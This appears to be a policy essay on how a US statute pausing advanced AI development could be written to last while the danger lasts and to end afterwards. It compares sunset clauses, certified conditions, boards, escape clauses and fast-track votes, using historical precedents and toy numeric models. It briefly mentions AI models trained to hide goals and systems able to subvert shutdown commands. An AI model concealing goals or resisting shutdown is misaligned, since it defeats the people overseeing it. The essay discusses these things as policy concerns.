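These losses matter much less to people who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a halt lasting as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". Governments could lift it once they had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. In the meantime, they would allow narrow systems, such as those for biology and medicine, and permit more kinds of AI as understanding improved. If the permitted systems delivered many of the cures people hope for, each year of the ban would do less harm.

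MIRI's draft agreement argues for preparing a long halt because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Governments could end a long halt early if the problem proved easier than expected. This argument is weaker for a statute that needs 60 senators to repeal, because it depends on governments being able to end the halt.

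The draft also argues against Bostrom's plan to pause later, when researchers have a more capable system to study. Researchers can't reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so developers might not stop in time. Once a dangerous system existed, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains another. Whether to pause now or later therefore depends on whether researchers could study such a system without losing control of it.

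How long a ban should last depends on how quickly the danger falls, as well as how great it is. If the chance of disaster were 99% today but fell by 10% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula for people now alive would be about 16 years. Anyone who thinks the chance will stay above 97% should never want superintelligence built, even if only people now alive count. Pessimists who favour a very long halt usually expect both great danger and slow safety research.

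Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced researchers. A permanent ban would still be a loss for them, though a ban that lasted 50 years too long would be a small sacrifice.

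## Can a ban be written to hold and still be lifted when it should be?

Congress can write a ban that partly meets both goals. The text can specify what happens if nobody acts, who has to find that the danger has passed, and how many votes it takes to end the ban. Most changes to these terms make it less likely that the ban is lifted too early but more likely that it is lifted too late, or the reverse. A few designs do better because they make the ban easier to end only after somebody credible has found that the danger has fallen.

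### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause requires a ban's supporters to find the votes to keep it. Suppose again that a ban passes the Senate by 62 votes to 38 under a willing president. If it has no end date, 22 supporters must switch before opponents can repeal it. If it expires unless Congress renews it, 41 senators can block the renewal, so only three supporters must switch. If the president opposes the ban, renewal takes 67 votes, so the ban would lapse even if no senator changed sides.

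The law professor Jacob Gersen defended temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), particularly as a response to newly recognised risks. Legislators know least about such a risk when they first act, and an expiry date makes them reconsider the law when they know more. A temporary law is also easier to pass, because opponents give up less, but harder to keep, because Congress has to pass it again. A drawback, according to Rebecca Kysar's article on tax law, *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), is that every expiry date gives lobbyists another reason to spend money and politicians another chance to collect it. AI companies could afford to lobby against a ban every time it came up for renewal.

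The federal ban on assault weapons shows how a popular ban can lapse. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The sponsors accepted a ten-year limit to win votes, and an early version passed the House by 216 to 214. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the whole bill by 90 to 8. House leaders never held a vote on a renewal. President George W. Bush had said he would sign one, and most Americans polled wanted it, but the ban ended that September. The House passed a new ban in 2022, by 217 to 213, and the Senate did not take it up.

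Evidence did little to settle the argument. In a 2004 study for the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper concluded that the ban's effect on gun violence, if any, had probably been too small to measure reliably, partly because older weapons and magazines had stayed legal. An AI pause could come up for renewal with similarly inconclusive evidence, because five years without a disaster would look much the same whether the pause had prevented one or had never been needed.

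By contrast, most of the temporary powers in the Patriot Act became permanent. The act passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress removed the expiry dates from fourteen of them but kept end dates on the other two and on a related power from 2004. It renewed those three repeatedly, once after letting them lapse for a day or so in 2015. They lapsed again in March 2020. Both chambers passed bills to revive them, but the versions differed, President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never passed a final bill. The powers still apply to investigations that began before the March 2020 lapse.

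A ban with an expiry date can become permanent, be renewed repeatedly or lapse by accident. Repeated renewal has been the usual outcome for the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops and the yearly riders on American spending bills.

The model of loose and sticky bans can show how much depends on those renewal votes. The danger again lasts 10 years, each year of the ban costs 1 unit, and the ban yields 50 units if it lasts all 10 years. Suppose that Congress votes every five years, with a chance a of renewing the ban while the danger lasts and a chance b once it has gone. The vote in year 10 comes just after the danger ends. Then

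net result = 50a − 5(1 + a) − 5ab / (1 − b)

| How Congress votes | Renewal chance during the danger (a) | Renewal chance afterwards (b) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal follows the evidence | 80% | 40% | +28 |
| Supporters usually fall short | 40% | 40% | +12 |
| Renewal is a habit | 95% | 95% | −53 |

The sticky ban scored +13 on the same assumptions. A sunset scores much higher if Congress pays attention to the danger, and far lower if Congress renews out of habit.

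The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to LegisTrack. The U.S. Senate text also forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements for developers, which include taking part in the programme. If the seven-year limit applied only to the programme, the ban on deployment could remain in force after the required tests had ended. Drafters can avoid this by listing every section that the sunset clause ends.

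### Conditions and the people who certify them

A ban tied to a condition can last as long as the danger does, if somebody applies the condition honestly. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely and they lacked safeguards. Under these pledges, each company would decide whether that had happened. A statute can give the decision to someone with less to gain, though officials also have interests of their own.

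In 2000 Congress allowed pharmacies and wholesalers to import cheaper prescription drugs if the health secretary first certified that imports would add no risk to public health and would save consumers a significant amount. Secretaries from both parties refused to certify this. Congress kept the condition when it rewrote the law in 2003, and no secretary gave the certification until September 2020. Secretaries were rarely blamed for refusing, but would have taken the blame for any contaminated pill if they had agreed.

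The Pressler Amendment of 1985 made the opposite mistake more likely. It barred most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. Pakistan was then helping the United States against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Bush declined to certify in 1990, after the Soviet troops had left.

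An official asked to certify that AI was safe would fear blame for a disaster but also face demands to keep up with China. The law could reduce both pressures by requiring a published finding from a body that neither promotes AI nor depends on the pause for its budget.

The choice of official also affects whether a court can review the decision. Judges can overturn a cabinet secretary's finding if it is arbitrary or ignores the evidence. They generally can't overturn a decision that a statute leaves to the president's discretion, as the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about the closure of a naval shipyard. But judges defer heavily to a secretary's predictions at the frontiers of science, so they would catch a secretary who ignored the evidence more often than one who weighed it badly. Court review would also delay lifting the ban if somebody challenged the decision.

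The condition for lifting a ban must also be achievable. California's nuclear ban depends on a federal waste decision that the state can't make. A 1970 federal act put marijuana in the most restricted class of drugs, partly because it had no accepted medical use, and the restrictions made it hard to run the trials that might have shown one. Campaigners filed the first petition to reclassify it in 1972, but the Justice Department did not propose doing so until 2024. A law that kept an AI pause in place until developers proved their systems safe could likewise obstruct the research needed to prove it.

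Drafters could set a more observable condition. For instance, it could require outside testers to find the hidden goal in at least 19 of 20 models that another team had trained to hide one. Developers might learn to pass that test without making their models safer in general, and success with today's models would be weak evidence about much stronger ones. But officials could at least tell whether anyone had met the condition.

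### Letting an agency lift the ban

Congress has let officials switch bans on and off since the early republic. An 1810 act let a lapsed trade ban return against either Britain or France if the president proclaimed that the other country had stopped interfering with American shipping. The Supreme Court upheld this in *The Brig Aurora* (1813).

The Court has been less willing to let presidents cancel laws on their own judgement. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), it struck down a power to cancel individual spending items and tax breaks that the president had just signed into law. It contrasted that power with older tariff laws under which the president had to act once he found certain facts. A clause under which the pause "shall end when the secretary finds" a stated fact is therefore safer in court than one that lets the president end it whenever he thinks best.

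Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is loose, and the Supreme Court kept it in 2025 when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three. An instruction to set the compute threshold according to measured capabilities and risks would probably pass. The Court has been stricter when agencies claimed major powers from vague statutes, so if Congress wants a department to be able to end the pause, it should grant that power explicitly.

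An AI law could not let the Senate alone, or a committee, veto a decision to lift the pause. Until 1983, many statutes let one chamber cancel an agency's decision by its own vote. In *INS v. Chadha*, the House had used such a veto to overturn immigration officials' decision not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a former student. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

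Congress can overturn agency rules by passing a resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The resolution is protected from the filibuster but needs the president's signature or a veto override. If the pause ended when the department published safety rules and Congress then cancelled those rules, the law would treat them as if they had never taken effect, and the department could not reissue them in substantially the same form. Companies could then argue that the pause had already ended, while their opponents could argue that it had resumed. The bill's drafters could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence that says whether the pause would resume.

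Congress could let an expert board decide when to end the pause, since it might seem a better judge than a department. Sanders and Casar's September bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of specialists, but only to advise. If Congress wanted the board's finding to end the pause, its members would have to be federal officers, appointed as the Constitution requires. A private body such as the National Academy of Sciences could safely advise on the decision but not make it.

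Boards can also stop working. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022, and more than 3,500 appeals piled up. A board's promised independence may not last either. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent commissions while the members' lawsuits continued.

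An agency with the power to lift a ban could lift it too early or too late, depending on who runs the agency. Limiting the size of each change would reduce the damage. If the secretary could no more than double the compute threshold each year, raising it from 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^26 operations would take five years.

### Escape at a price

Some agreements let a government break a rule if it accepts a penalty. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) explains why this can work. In her model, a government hands interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. People then expect low inflation, but the banker may respond too little to a severe shock. The government does best if it can overrule the banker at a penalty that is more than zero but not prohibitive. In ordinary times, overruling is not worth the penalty. In a severe shock, the banker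 adjusts interest rates just enough to avoid being overruled.

A pause on AI could use the same rule. The president would suspend it only if

harm from keeping the pause − harm from lifting it > price of suspending it

with both harms as the president sees them. If the price is 30 and lobbying makes suspension worth 20 to the president, the pause holds. An epidemic that a banned system could help to stop might make it worth 60, and the pause would give way. But so would a false report that China was about to build superintelligence, if the president believed it. The price filters out weak reasons and lets through strong ones that are mistaken.

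Rosendorff and Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments can't predict when an industry at home will demand protection, so they are more willing to sign an agreement that lets them break its rules temporarily. Using this escape clause must carry a penalty, or they would use it constantly. In March 2002, President George W. Bush invoked such a clause to put tariffs of up to 30% on steel, planned to last three years. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs, the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports, and Bush dropped them after 21 months.

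Presidents routinely used the waiver in the Jerusalem embassy law because almost nothing discouraged them from doing so. To discourage routine use, a waiver in an AI ban might last 180 days, require the president to publish the evidence behind it, and need a vote in Congress before it could be used again. If the pause were part of an agreement with China, using the waiver could also require the United States to give Chinese inspectors more access to American data centers.

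Penalties can also work as an escape clause, even if Congress doesn't intend it. S. 2938 sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. If courts imposed only the minimum, a company that expected to earn $1 billion a year from an illegal system could pay the fine and still profit. The September bill would make this harder. Individuals who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

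### Votes that nobody can block

A fast-track law guarantees a vote by setting a deadline, forbidding amendments and limiting debate. A committee chair then can't hold the measure in committee, and 41 senators can't filibuster it.

The best-known American example is the closing of military bases. Members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases but fought to keep their own, and the Pentagon closed no major base between 1977 and 1988. Congress then set up independent commissions to draw up lists of closures. Under the 1990 version of the law, the president had to accept or reject the commission's whole list. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless both chambers passed a resolution against them within 45 days, which the president could veto. Congress never stopped a list, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against doing so. Five rounds between 1988 and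 2005 shut more than 300 sites, but Congress has refused to authorise another round.

This design suits a decision that harms a few determined opponents and benefits many other people. Lifting an AI ban would do the opposite, because a rich industry would gain at once while everyone shared the risk. If the ban ended unless Congress objected, the industry would need the support of only one chamber, or of a president backed by a third of either chamber, for the ban to end. A guaranteed vote on whether to lift the ban is more cautious, since the ban continues if the vote fails.

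Allowing repeal by simple majority would still weaken the ban. In the 62–38 example, repeal would take 13 senators switching sides instead of 22. Congress could allow the easier route only in years when an expert board had found that the danger had fallen, and require 60 votes in other years.

Suppose that opponents have a 10% chance a year of lifting the ban when they need 51 votes and a 2% chance when they need 60. The board wrongly opens the easier route in one year out of ten while the danger lasts, and rightly opens it in eight years out of ten afterwards. The yearly chances of lifting are then

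during the danger: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

afterwards: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

If success is worth 50, the model of loose and sticky bans gives this arrangement a score of about +20, compared with about +7 for a ban that always needs 51 votes to lift and about −9 for one that always needs 60. If the board opened the easier route half the time regardless of the danger, the score would fall to about +10, so about half of the +20 depends on the board's judgement.

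Fast-track procedures can also fail, because they are rules of each chamber and either chamber can change its own rules. In April 2008 President Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia under a law that guaranteed a vote within 90 session days. Two days later the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadline, and Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

### Lifting in stages, with room for research

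Congress could also write a ban that ends gradually. The compute threshold might double after each year without a serious incident, and stop rising if one occurred. A mistaken increase would then allow slightly stronger systems instead of every banned system, and researchers could learn from each stage. This approach works less well if the danger appears suddenly at some level of capability, because the stage before it might look harmless.

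A promise to review the evidence is much weaker than a schedule. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and promised to reconsider it by 1990. Its scientists spent years designing a cautious method for setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994. The moratorium is still in force, because lifting it requires three-quarters of the votes and many members now oppose whaling on principle.

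The whaling convention also lets governments issue permits for scientific research. Japan used them to kill more than 10,000 whales after the moratorium began, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's main Antarctic programme was not "for purposes of scientific research". Companies could exploit a research exemption in an AI ban in the same way, since they can describe almost any training run as research.

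Exemptions have worked better where applicants had to justify them again each year. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, ended most use of the pesticide methyl bromide in rich countries in 2005 but allowed exemptions for farmers without good alternatives. The American exemptions for 2005 came to more than a third of the country's 1991 consumption. By 2016 they were below 1%.

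The September bill needs some exemption for safety work. Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting commands to shut down. Removing a capability usually means modifying the system, which the bill would forbid during the pause. Unless the final text makes an exception, a developer might be unable to train a dangerous flaw out of a covered system. Congress could permit such repairs, and experiments on existing systems, if researchers worked in a secure facility and released nothing. Casar has also spoken of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call, and patients' groups would probably ask for permits too.

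### Three ways to redraft the pause

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as introduced, the pause ends when the new department is fully staffed and has set its rules. Suppose Congress replaced that clause and kept the 10^25 threshold.

One version would end the pause five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, so a deadlocked Congress would let it lapse. If the department had never opened, the companies would go from a pause to no federal licensing, which is the worst case of lifting the pause too early. Even if the danger had grown, supporters would need 60 senators and a willing president by a fixed date to renew it. A frightening incident might produce those votes, as the attacks of 2001 did for the Patriot Act, but a danger that only specialists could see might not. An automatic extension of, say, six months would at least prevent a lapse caused by Congress running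 out of time.

Under another version, the pause would last until six members of a nine-member board found that developers could train larger systems without a serious risk of losing control of them. A working board could make this finding even if Congress were deadlocked over AI policy. But if the Senate confirmed nobody, no board could make the finding, and the pause would continue until Congress repealed it. If the board lacked a quorum after 18 months, the law could let a substitute, such as the secretary of commerce, make the decision, but that would give a president who wanted to end the pause a reason to leave the seats empty. An honest board would withhold its finding if the danger grew, but a president could fill the board with members who would approve anything, so this version needs staggered terms and published reasons.

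The fast-track version would keep the pause in force but require both chambers to vote every two years on whether to end it. If the chambers disagreed, the pause would continue. The vote would take place on schedule even if the department had no staff, although members would know less about the risk. If the danger grew, Congress would not have to act to keep the pause. The main risk is that 51 senators, a House majority and a sympathetic president would end it after a lobbying campaign.

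None of these versions deals with a growing danger from systems trained below the threshold, and if the department is unstaffed, there is no secretary to lower it. Congress could make the threshold halve each year unless the secretary set a different figure. After five years it would be about 3 × 10^23, which would cover more dangerous systems but also many smaller developers. This would help both the sunset and fast-track versions, because the pause can stay in force under either one without a working department.

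The fast-track vote handles an empty department and a deadlocked Congress better than the other versions do. Opening this simple-majority route only after the board makes a finding would make the ban less likely to be lifted early. If the board had no quorum, the 60-vote route would still be open.

### What advocates and critics say about fixed terms

Few campaigners for a pause now ask for a fixed term. Some treat the six months in the 2023 open letter as a way to open the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign that letter because he thought it asked for too little, and wrote in *Time* that a moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide". PauseAI and the Statement on Superintelligence both tie the end of a halt to evidence about safety. Some supporters care less about how long a pause lasts than about what follows it, and see little use in one if AI development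 then resumes as usual.

They have a good argument against a date that everyone knows in advance. An uncertain end date forces a company to either pay every year to stay ready or give up. With a five-year sunset, it can wait and pay mostly in the last year or two. All developers would also restart on the same day, possibly with much better chips.

Critics worry more that nobody could meet the conditions for lifting a ban. A single five-year term would avoid the indefinite pause that Matthew Barnett fears, though repeated renewals could still lead to one. For people uneasy about lasting pauses, such as Scott Alexander, an end date limits the harm a mistaken ban can do.

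The two sides disagree partly about what should happen if Congress does nothing. Advocates expect Congress to be slow to renew a pause that is still necessary, and critics expect it to be slow to end one that isn't. The histories of the assault weapons ban and the drug import law suggest that both are right. A compromise might set a condition for lifting the pause and a date by which Congress must vote on it, so that the pause couldn't lapse by accident or continue without anyone having to defend it.

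The table rates each design against a statute with no end date, which needs 60 senators and the president to repeal.

| Design | If nobody acts | Early lifting | Late lifting | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year sunset | Ban ends | Much more likely | Less likely, unless renewal becomes a habit | A short automatic extension |
| Condition certified by an official | Ban continues | More likely if the official is under pressure to approve | Less likely if the official is willing to sign | A measurable test and court review |
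| Agency or board that can lift the ban | Ban continues | More likely under a hostile president | Less likely if the body has members | Limits on each change, and a substitute if seats are empty |
| Escape clause at a price | Ban continues | Slightly more likely, mainly in a crisis | Less likely | A time limit on each suspension |
| Guaranteed vote by simple majority | Ban continues | More likely | Less likely | A vote triggered by the calendar |
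| Ban ends unless Congress objects | Ban ends once a commission and the president propose it | Much more likely | Much less likely | A high bar for the commission's proposal |
| Simple-majority vote only after an expert finding | Ban continues | Slightly more likely | Less likely if the experts judge well | The 60-vote route as a fallback |
| Staged lifting with research permits | Next stage begins if no incident occurs | More likely, but each mistake is smaller | Less likely | An automatic stop after an incident, and yearly renewal of permits |
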